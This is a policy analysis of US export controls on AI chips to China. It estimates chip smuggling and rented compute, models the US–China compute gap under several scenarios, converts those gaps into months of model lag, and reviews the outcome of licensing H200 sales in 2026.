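Epoch AI uses a central detection rate of 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. Its full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, almost the same spread as in the table. The central rate is based on studies of other crimes, where detection rates are about 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. The comparison makes some sense because catching a repeat offender often exposes earlier deals. But no one has measured the rate for chips, and further court cases won't settle it. Checks on where exported chips are could narrow the range.

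Epoch also estimates the total from sales in China, multiplying the number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, most of them handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then scales the result up, assuming that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

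Epoch combines the two methods into its headline figure of 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The agreement between the methods is mildly reassuring, but they are not fully independent, since both draw on several of the same cases and depend on a guess about what reporters missed.

### How far the estimates disagree

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the main earlier estimate of chip smuggling in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). They ran thousands of simulations, modelling small and large smuggling operations separately and drawing the number and size of orders from ranges based on press reports. The median for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90 per cent range of about 20,000 to 800,000. As a rough check, they searched Chinese marketplaces for controlled chips and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of around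 100,000 H100s, but they called those data patchy and probably unreliable.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a larger estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 without naming its source. The source is most likely Epoch, whose estimate of 660,000 comes to 466,000 when counted in chips, with a range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. ChinaTalk also published an estimate of 452,000, but that one is in H100 equivalents and corresponds to only 378,000 chips. CSET's figure therefore probably shouldn't count as evidence separate from Epoch's.

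Grunewald's forecast of China's compute for 2026 allowed for 20,000 smuggled B300 equivalents, with a range of 2,000 to 100,000. A B300 is equivalent to 2.3 to 3.5 H100s, depending on the method, so his central figure is about 46,000 to 70,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch's median estimate for 2025 alone is much higher, at 480,000 H100 equivalents.

SemiAnalysis goes much higher. Nanos and colleagues state that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, presumably in all years combined. IFP puts the power draw of a server with eight B300s at about 14 kilowatts, or 1.75 per chip, so

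*1,500,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.75 kilowatts per chip ≈ 860,000 chips*

That is about 2.0 million H100 equivalents at the lower conversion rate. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers are rated at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so if all the chips were H100s, there would be about 1.2 million. Both estimates fall by almost a quarter if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling and other equipment that adds 30 per cent to the servers' consumption. A reasonable range is therefore 0.9 million to 2.0 million H100 equivalents.

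| Estimate | Period | As published | H100 equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 0.10 million (0.01–0.60) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 chips | 0.45 million (0.19–1.3) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 chips | 0.66 million (0.29–1.6) |
| Grunewald's forecast | 2026 | 20,000 B300 equivalents | 0.05–0.07 million (0.005–0.35) |
| Nanos and colleagues | Not stated | More than 1.5 gigawatts | 0.9–2.0 million |

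The first three estimates are compatible, partly because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch used much of the CNAS method for its grey-market calculation. The last two are hard to reconcile. If Epoch's median is right up to 2025, SemiAnalysis's claim implies at least another 240,000 H100 equivalents in 2026, and perhaps 1.3 million. That is about four to twenty times Grunewald's central forecast.

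The public trade data fall between the two estimates. The $11 billion of imports implies 220,000 chips, which would be more than double the top of Grunewald's range if they were all B300s, but within it if they were H200s. At 1.75 kilowatts each, they would account for only about a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source, and they say much of their evidence is private. SemiAnalysis sells that data to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check it. The trade records make Grunewald's forecast look too low, but they don't establish the gigawatt figure.

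In one of Epoch's cases, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. Nvidia's 2025 claim that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, is therefore no longer tenable.

Nvidia also called building data centres from smuggled products "a losing proposition", according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, an anonymous repost of a Financial Times investigation. This argument is stronger, because chips without the maker's support probably break down more often and stay broken longer, so the estimates may overstate how much useful compute China gains. Still, buyers who pay several times the American price for a server evidently expect it to work.

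### One total, three denominators

Epoch's figure of 660,000 H100 equivalents can serve as the diverted total. The May 2026 post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts all the AI chips sold since 2022 at about 20 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The remaining 18 per cent, in other countries, is about 3.6 million H100 equivalents. If the smuggled chips passed through third countries first, adding them back brings the total shipped to those countries to about 4.3 million.

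According to Epoch, the 300,000 chips in the known cases equal roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, so those two sources supplied about 1.2 million. Including all smuggled chips, China acquired about 1.9 million.

| Denominator | H100 equivalents | Diversion rate | Rate across Epoch's range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All AI chips sold | 20 million | 3 per cent | 1–8 per cent |
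| Chips shipped to third countries | 4.3 million | 15 per cent | 7–31 per cent |
| China's acquisitions from all sources | 1.9 million | 35 per cent | 19–57 per cent |

The inputs have slightly different end dates, so the percentages are approximate. The last row covers several years, but the yearly rate is similar. In 2025 China acquired about 480,000 H100 equivalents from smugglers, about 725,000 from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and at most 220,000 in the form of H20s. Smuggled chips were 34 to 40 per cent of the total.

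The 3 per cent figure is the least informative, because most chips are at little risk of diversion. Five large American cloud companies hold 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and mostly keep it in their own buildings. The third-country rate better indicates how well exporters and local governments police the trade. China's acquisitions are the right denominator for judging how much smuggling weakens the controls.

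Even the 35 per cent figure leaves out the TSMC dies that Huawei obtained illegally, because Epoch counts the chips that contain them as domestic. All the Ascend chips shipped in 2024 and 2025 total about 0.8 million H100 equivalents. If all of them contained TSMC dies, about three-quarters of the compute China acquired would have come from breaches of the controls. The true share is probably lower, since SMIC made some of the dies, but it could easily be more than half.

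### Remote access and the November rule

None of these estimates includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Such rentals were legal for most of the controls' history. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces their legality to a January 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014.

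Rented compute may well exceed smuggled compute. The post on cloud rentals estimates that Chinese companies could have access to between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents, and the lower figure is already as large as Epoch's central estimate of all the compute smuggled through 2025. The range is based on the 16 million H100 equivalents that the main American cloud companies hold, minus what American laboratories rent. The upper figure is a limit on what could be available to Chinese customers, and nobody has shown that they use anything close to it.

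It was unclear whether some rentals and purchases abroad were legal. Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, some sellers apparently concluded that this requirement had lapsed too. Feith says that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could buy Blackwell servers for months. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* (2026) reports that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 saying the requirement had been in force all along. Under BIS's reading, those sales were diversion, though the sellers apparently considered them lawful.

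The November rule brings large rentals under the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a foreign data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case.
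- Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the end customer is, unless the buyer belongs to an American company and the exporter reports the sale.
- Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, is exempt from the remote-access requirement.

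"Significant" means that the chips have a combined score of more than 12 million points on the government's performance measure. An H100 scores about 15,800 and a B300 about 60,000, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s or 200 B300s. A company could fine-tune a model or serve a modest number of users below that limit, but the frontier training run costed earlier would need 100,000 B300s for 64 days. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS counts data centres together if they are linked and work as one, and that the rule also applies when a data centre changes customers after the chips have arrived.

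The rule still seems to leave one gap. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, but Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from elsewhere.

### When demand moves

The diversion rate can fall while Chinese companies lose no compute. Suppose smugglers take 200,000 of the 1 million chips shipped to third countries in a year, and Chinese companies rent another 300,000 abroad. Stricter checks then halve the smuggling, and the companies that can no longer buy smuggled chips rent 100,000 more. The diversion rate drops from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, but Chinese companies still have access to 500,000 chips.

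Chinese buyers have probably switched between smuggled and legal chips as the rules changed. After the United States blocked the H20 in April 2025, Chinese distributors sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in about three months. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July, grey-market demand seemed to ease, according to Epoch AI, though Beijing then limited H20 imports and nobody knows whether smuggling recovered. A low diversion rate when licensing is generous may therefore be due more to the licences than to enforcement.

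The November rule could increase demand for smuggled chips from companies that lose their rented ones. It could also make the measured rate jump without any change in what Chinese companies do, because an unlicensed rental above the limit was legal on 18 November and may be a violation once the transition period ends.

Grey-market prices can help explain a fall in smuggling. The price of smuggled servers should fall if buyers have found legal chips or rentals, and rise if enforcement has cut the supply. Prices rose in November 2026. By then buyers were losing access to rentals and, according to Korean press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Losing rentals tends to increase smuggling and stopping shipments tends to reduce it, but both raise the price, so we can't infer from the price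 alone how many chips were getting through.

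## Scenario models of the compute gap

Chinese companies can switch between licensed, domestic, smuggled and rented chips, so the effect of a rule depends on their total supply from all four sources. Scenario models add up the sources, compare the total with American compute, and repeat the calculation with one policy changed. Their published results for 2026 and 2027 range from a slight Chinese advantage to a 31-fold American one, and a few assumptions account for most of the variation.

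### Adding up the sources

The basic model has two lines:

*Chinese compute = legal imports + domestic output + diverted chips + remote access*

*compute gap = American compute ÷ Chinese compute*

The estimates in earlier sections are enough for a rough model. About 14.4 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. China got about 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic production, and 0.66 million from smuggling. The lowest estimate of how many its companies could rent is 0.67 million. The table assumes the rented chips are in the United States, so it subtracts them from the American total.

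| Sources counted | Chinese compute, in H100 equivalents | Compute gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports and domestic output | 1.2 million | 12 |
| The same, plus diverted chips | 1.9 million | 7.7 |
| The same, plus 0.67 million rented chips | 2.5 million | 5.4 |
| The same, but with 3 million rented chips | 4.9 million | 2.3 |

Ending smuggling and rentals would widen the gap from 5.4 to 12 with no change in legal sales. Rentals affect the gap more than any other input, but the evidence for them is the weakest. The 3 million in the last row is an illustration, though it is well within the published range of 0.67 million to 9 million.

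The result also depends on how the analyst converts different chips into one unit. If the US had 6 million B300s and China had 2 million H100s, the US would have 11 times as much compute by the US government's performance score, but 7 times as much by 16-bit arithmetic performance. No single conversion suits every use, because the gap between countries with different chips is different for training than for running models. IFP estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, has an advantage over the older H200 of about 1.5 times in training, and anywhere from almost none to fivefold in running models.

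A model can measure the compute gap using all the chips installed at a given date or only those added in a year, and the results can differ widely. Suppose the United States starts a year with 70 units of compute and China with 10, a ratio of 7 to 1. If the United States adds 90 units and China adds 3, the ratio of additions is 30 to 1, but the ratio of installed compute at the end of the year is about 12 to 1.

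### What drives the B30A result

IFP's model of October 2025 counts additions. It covers chips made in 2026 and asks what would happen if Washington let Nvidia sell the B30A, its half-speed Blackwell chip, to China. IFP assumes that American companies produce 6.89 million B300 equivalents that year and Chinese companies 167,000. It gives the United States 75 per cent of the American chips that don't go to China and other countries the rest. If exports stop and nobody smuggles, the gap is

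*6.89 million × 0.75 ÷ 167,000 = 31*

IFP then adds chips to the Chinese side. It runs most scenarios twice, once assuming that manufacturers make extra chips for China (elastic supply) and once assuming that every chip sold there is one that another customer doesn't get (inelastic supply).

| Scenario for 2026 | American chips reaching China, in B300 equivalents | Gap, elastic supply | Gap, inelastic supply |
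| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban, no smuggling | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Ban, some smuggling | 0.28 million | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Conservative B30A sales | 1.1 million | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Baseline B30A sales | 2.0 million | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Aggressive sales by all US chipmakers | 3.1 million | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The conservative case assumes that China buys 26 per cent of Nvidia's planned production, which was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. The baseline case raises that to 45 per cent, on the theory that Chinese firms would stockpile. (For the aggressive case with elastic supply, IFP's text gives 31 per cent of the whole industry's planned production, but the published gap of 1.6 follows from 45 per cent.)

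The 31-fold gap under a perfect ban depends almost entirely on the figure for Chinese production. Epoch AI's later forecast for Huawei, scaled up to include other Chinese makers, comes to about 290,000 B300 equivalents at IFP's conversion rate. Using that figure cuts the gap from 31 to 18. The gap under conservative sales falls only from 4.0 to 3.6, because most of China's compute would then be imported. IFP's conclusion that B30A sales would leave a gap of less than 4 is therefore much more robust than its estimate of the gap without them.

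Smuggling affects the gap even more. IFP assumes that smugglers divert 4 per cent of American production, a share it derives from CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024. CNAS's range was 20,000 to 800,000. Scaling that range to 2026 in the same way gives a gap of 25 at the low end and 3 at the high end. At the high end, China would have more compute under a badly enforced ban than under IFP's conservative sales scenario with no smuggling. The scenarios leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so even the row with smuggling probably overstates the American advantage.

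Supply elasticity matters little when China buys few chips, but in the aggressive case it determines which country ends up ahead. Long delivery times for B300s in late 2026 suggest that supply was fairly inelastic, at least in the short run.

### Trade or enforcement

Rhodium Group's December 2026 scenarios run to 2030 and compare American installed compute with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In the transactional scenario, President Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud companies. The ratio of American to Chinese compute then peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls to 5 or 3 by 2030, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

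In the enforcement scenario, the US government polices remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The gap doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 it reaches 17 if Chinese production grows slowly, but falls to 5 if production grows quickly.

It helps to turn the 2030 gaps upside down and express Chinese compute as a percentage of American compute:

| Policy | Slow growth in Chinese production | Fast growth in Chinese production |
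| --- | --- | --- |
| Transactional | Gap of 5 (20 per cent) | Gap of 3 (33 per cent) |
| Robust enforcement | Gap of 17 (6 per cent) | Gap of 5 (20 per cent) |

In percentage terms, Chinese production and export policy appear to matter about equally. Fast growth in production adds 13 or 14 points under either policy, and the transactional policy adds 13 or 14 points at either rate of growth. The match may be less exact than it looks because the published gaps are rounded to whole numbers. Rhodium calls production the dominant variable towards the end of the enforcement scenario, where faster growth reduces the gap from 17 to 5. That drop makes the effect of production look larger because, when Chinese compute is small, a little extra compute greatly reduces the ratio.

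The comparison changes if enforcement itself affects Chinese production. If the controls push China to build chips faster, the relevant comparison is between enforcement with fast growth and trade with slow growth. Both give a gap of 5 in 2030, so enforcement gains nothing by then. If shortages of memory and tools hold Huawei back regardless of demand for its chips, the relevant comparison is between the two policies within one column, where enforcement gives a clearly larger gap. The evidence on Huawei's output favours the second view for the next year or two but is less informative about 2030.

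The gap also counts rented and owned chips equally, although Washington could end the rentals. That matters for the transactional scenario, whose supporters are betting that dependence on American compute will give the United States leverage. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either.

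### From a gap to months

A compute gap can be turned into time if the largest training runs grow at a steady rate. Suppose they grow by a factor *g* each year, and Chinese developers always have 1/*G* as much compute for theirs. They reach today's American level once growth has made up for the gap, that is, when *g* multiplied by itself over *t* years equals *G*. Solving for *t* and converting to months gives

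*months = 12 × ln(G) ÷ ln(g)*

McGuire estimates that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, a sixfold compute gap equals 15 months of growth and a twelvefold gap equals 21 months. Heffernan (2026), in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, gives a newer rate of five times a year, which shortens the gaps to 13 and 19 months. His article is on a trading news site, so the older rate is probably safer, but the choice of rate changes the results by only about a tenth.

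At a growth rate of 4.2 times a year, each doubling of the gap adds just under six months to the lag. By this formula, even the strict enforcement in Rhodium's scenario would set Chinese developers back by only about half a year in 2027. Because the conversion is logarithmic, errors in the gap have a relatively small effect on the lag. IFP put the American advantage in AI supercomputing at about fivefold in October 2025, and a year later other estimates put the advantage in total compute at sevenfold and ninefold. These estimates convert to lags of 13, 16 and 18 months.

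The formula assumes that Chinese training runs grow as fast as American ones. If they grew only threefold a year, closing a sixfold gap would take almost 20 months, not 15. Enforcement is supposed to slow this growth, so the formula probably understates enforcement's effect over several years.

### Why the observed lags are shorter

Measured lags between American and Chinese models are about half as long as the formula implies. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang reports a sevenfold compute gap and an American lead of six to nine months, but the formula gives 16 months for a gap of that size. Epoch's average lag is seven months, and CAISI's estimates for 2026 are six and eight months.

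The largest part of the difference probably comes from better methods. The formula gives the time needed to match an American training run in size, but a developer who trains later needs less compute for the same result. At Scharre's rate of one halving every 8.4 months, methods improve 2.7-fold each year. If Chinese developers have the same methods as American ones at any given date, the two kinds of growth multiply:

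*months = 12 × ln(G) ÷ ln(4.2 × 2.7)*

| Gap | Rhodium scenario | Months to match compute | Months to match capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Transactional, 2030, fast Chinese growth | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | Transactional with slow growth, or enforcement with fast growth, 2030 | 13 | 8 |
| 7 | Transactional, 2027 | 16 | 10 |
| 12 | Enforcement, 2027 | 21 | 12 |
| 17 | Enforcement, 2030, slow Chinese growth | 24 | 14 |

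With this correction, a sevenfold compute gap gives a lag of 10 months, not far above the observed lags. The correction also cuts the effect of doubling the gap from almost six months to about three and a half. It depends on Chinese developers learning new methods quickly, so more secrecy in American laboratories would move the lag back towards the uncorrected estimate.

The gap between individual companies is also smaller than the gap between countries. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, but that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. If both figures are right, the leading Chinese developer's share of Chinese compute is about 2.6 times its American rival's share of US compute. A 3.5-fold gap converts to a lag of about six months with the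 correction for methods, almost exactly what CAISI found for GLM-5.2. The agreement is partly luck, since distillation should shorten the lag further.

A developer short of compute can also prioritise its most visible work, the final training runs, because they need only a small share of research compute (about a tenth at OpenAI in 2024). A Chinese rival with a sixth of OpenAI's compute could match those runs by devoting 60 per cent of its compute to them, but one with a twelfth couldn't match them even by using all of it. This is one reason why widening the gap from 6 to 12 could hurt more than the formula suggests.

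Protecting the final run leaves the developer far less compute for experiments. In this example, if OpenAI has 100 units of research compute, it uses 10 on final runs and 90 on experiments. The Chinese rival has almost 17 units, uses 10 on the same final runs and has less than 7 left, so a sixfold gap in compute becomes a 13-fold gap in experiments. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes the general point that export controls affect a single training run less easily than a whole ecosystem. A shortage would then show up last in the lag between the best models.

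Fewer experiments slow research, but less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute might make research 1.9 times as fast (close to the square root of 3.5), because researchers can't run every experiment at the same time. If two laboratories started level and learned nothing from each other, the slower one would be almost six months behind after one year and almost a year behind after two. A constant compute gap would therefore produce a growing lag, whereas the formula gives a constant one. Observed lags have not grown steadily since 2023, probably because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American work.

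Forecasters who put the most weight on compute can still expect China to be only months behind the United States. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* attributes the American lead to compute, but in its scenario China trails by only three to six months through 2028, helped by stolen research secrets and model weights.

### National totals and single sites

Writing for CSIS, Harithas argued that concentrated compute matters more than national totals. If he is right, China could have one laboratory as well equipped as any in America despite a sixfold or even twelvefold gap in national compute, provided that Beijing directs enough chips to it. When he wrote, the largest American training clusters had about 100,000 chips. He judged that China could probably already build a cluster of that size, and could possibly keep pace as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000 chips. He expected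 concentrating chips this way to fail only once a single model needed millions of them.

The best evidence so far from actual sites goes against Harithas. Huawei's Horinger site has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity in Epoch AI's comparison, a 14-fold gap. This is larger than any estimate of the national gap, so on this comparison China's chips are less concentrated than America's. If Colossus 2 has about 555,000 Blackwell chips, Horinger has the equivalent of roughly 90,000 to 150,000 H100s. China seems to have built a cluster of the size Harithas named, but by then the largest American site was more than ten times as big.

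Comparing two sites can't establish the overall compute gap. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and a developer may have more compute elsewhere, including smuggled Nvidia chips or rented ones abroad. Harithas himself expected China to hide large clusters, for example in old aluminium smelters, where their power use would attract less attention. He also cited reports that Chinese developers already train models across several sites, which would make the size of any one building less important.

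To match Colossus 2 with Huawei chips, China would have to use all of Huawei's output for a year and a half or more, leaving none for other users in the country. The site has the computing power of about 1.3 million to 2.1 million H100s, and Epoch expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 0.88 million in 2026. Electricity would be less of a problem, and TIME suggests that China's abundant supply could become critical if the country had more chips.

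Imports would make concentration much easier. McGuire considered a case in which Nvidia sold 3 million H200s to China in 2026 and Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided them equally. Each company could have built a data centre of 750,000 chips, almost three times as powerful as the largest in the world in December 2025. That number of chips would have kept a company among the leaders only briefly, because by November 2026 the same data centre would have had only about a third to three-fifths of Colossus 2's capacity.

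A country's total compute still determines how much AI it can use once it has trained a model. Parrack supposes that China puts half its compute into research and that the United States matches that amount. If the US started with nine units of compute to China's one, it would have 8.5 units left to run models and China would have 0.5, a 17-fold advantage. The concentration argument therefore applies best to the delay in training a frontier model and only weakly to large-scale economic or military use.

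### How long a rule takes to affect models

In a scenario, the compute gap can double in 2027 without affecting any model released that year. A Chinese company that gets permission to buy chips needs perhaps 6 to 12 months to obtain and install them, and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them. Chips approved in January 2027 would therefore first affect new models between January 2028 and mid-2029. The company could use them to run existing models much sooner.

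Controls on memory and tools take longer to have an effect. After the December 2024 rule on HBM, stockpiles kept Huawei supplied through 2025, and the shortage seemed to worsen only in the summer of 2026, about a year and a half after the rule. A new ban on chipmaking tools leaves existing machines running, so it mainly affects factories that China hasn't built yet. A ban introduced in 2025 might reduce chip production from the late 2020s and affect AI models from about 2030.

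Rules on remote access should work fastest, because they can remove compute that developers are already using. The November rule gives existing providers until February 2027. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the consultancy's reporting, chips already on their way when the rule appeared can still arrive until 21 December. It also reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled within about two weeks. Suppliers reacted before the deadlines. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Super Micro told customers in Southeast Asia they couldn't ship servers already on order, and that banks suspended loans for related projects.

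The choice of rule therefore depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives. If it arrives by 2028, restricting rentals and finished chips could still make a difference, but new limits on chipmaking tools would come too late. If progress is more gradual, the limits on tools matter more, because they determine which column of Rhodium's table applies to China.

These delays also make it hard to estimate the controls' effect statistically. The gaps in IFP's and Rhodium's models follow from assumptions about supply and policy, and neither model compares outcomes before and after past rules. Such a comparison would have to separate overlapping effects. If a change takes 12 to 30 months to reach a new model, a model released in December 2026 could reflect the HBM ban, the AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal, and the blocking and reopening of H20 sales. The restrictions on distillation also overlap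 with the newest rules. Comparing Chinese developers with one another may work better than comparing outcomes before and after a rule. If, after February 2027, developers that relied on renting chips abroad fall behind those that owned their chips, the remote-access rule is a likely cause, since both groups face the same limits on distillation.

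## One decision scored on all four measures

In January 2026 the United States began to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to buyers in China. The decision is a useful test of the four measures because analysts published numerical forecasts of its effects, and a congressional committee later released the licence records. Washington approved almost exactly as many chips as one forecast allowed for. By December, at most about a tenth of those chips seem to have reached Chinese buyers, mainly because Beijing kept the rest out.

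### The terms of the rule

BIS used to presume that it would refuse any licence to send such chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review from 15 January. It covers chips that score below 21,000 on the government's performance measure, which includes the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The main conditions are:

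- Shipments of a product to China and Macau can total at most half of what American customers have received for use in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the sales won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from comparable or better chips for American users.
- The buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited users from reaching the chips over a network, and the exporter must list any remote users linked to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
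- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States before they leave.

BIS still presumes refusal for chips shipped from outside the United States and for Chinese companies' data centres in third countries.

The testing condition also made it possible to tax the sales. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips would normally go straight to China. Sending them through the United States makes them American imports. A proclamation of 14 January put a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips that White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes as "not intended for use in the United States".

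### What forecasters expected

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that the cap would allow about 890,000 chips, half the previous year's American sales of the two models. That many chips would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected 2026 level. IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much compute as xAI's Colossus 2 had in March 2026. It also thought that American exporters had almost no way to verify who used the chips in China.

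IFP made its main forecast, in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), before the rule existed. It forecast that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much 2026-made compute as China if nobody exported or smuggled chips. Unrestricted H200 sales would shrink that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, though the detailed results give 1.3 at the low end. The ranges are wide because IFP varied Chinese demand and whether American developers could use Blackwell's very fast 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks. IFP also expected Chinese laboratories to pay about 50 per cent more to train on H200s than American laboratories pay to train on the newest chips.

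A later IFP analysis looked at what the sales would cost American buyers. An H200 needs six stacks of HBM and Nvidia's B200 needs eight of the same type. If the supply of memory is fixed, then

*100,000 H200s × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s not made*

Each B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, so for every H200 made for China, the United States loses 1.7 times that chip's performance in B200s, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). This applies only to new production. Nvidia already had about 700,000 H200s in stock, and IFP found only weak evidence that American customers wanted those at the price offered to China, about $27,000 each.

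### The dependence argument

The administration and Nvidia expected the sales to strengthen America's position. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, predicted in a bureau statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, said in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

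According to this argument, Chinese developers already prefer Nvidia's chips and write their software for them, so Huawei would lose customers if they could buy those chips legally. Huawei would then have less revenue to develop its next generation of chips and fewer users to help it find faults in its software. Chinese AI companies would continue to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

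IFP disputed the claim that Huawei would lose customers. It argued that Chinese factories can't make enough chips to meet demand, so American chips would add to China's supply without replacing domestic ones. IFP also expected Beijing to protect its chipmakers with procurement rules whatever Washington did.

The argument also requires Beijing to let the chips in, which David Sacks already doubted in January. On the day BIS posted the rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that Sacks had described China as "rejecting" the H200.

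### Licences and deliveries

Exporters asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, or 26 per cent. The numbers come from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made public on 19 November. The records cover Nvidia and AMD approvals from December 2025 to May 2026.

Accounts differ on how carefully BIS reviewed the applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals. Every application rated the risk of diversion as "low", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Nvidia's applications also named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman suspects are smuggling fronts.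 Nvidia replied that the process took more than half a year and imposed strict conditions. Stacy Rasgon, a financial analyst, thought that approving one chip in four did not look indiscriminate.

Deliveries were far smaller. On 11 May the records still listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped". In July Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in August, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), and by early November several large internet companies had received about that many.

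Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales of these chips to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips. The company-by-company reports imply at least 30,000, so a reasonable range for deliveries is 30,000 to 90,000.

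### Beijing's limits

China responded to the American licences by approving imports case by case. In the summer, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, according to reporting by The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Tang and Tran noted that regulators also made some purchases of foreign chips conditional on buying domestic ones.

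Most of the licensed chips had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that they were to remain in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to two people who spoke to Reuters.

That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion, almost seven times the company's licensed sales in the quarter. Kessler had said in July that very few H200s had reached the mainland or Hong Kong. Perhaps most of the stock arrived after that and Nvidia hadn't yet recorded it as sold, or perhaps the sources overstated the number, but in either case Chinese developers weren't using those chips.

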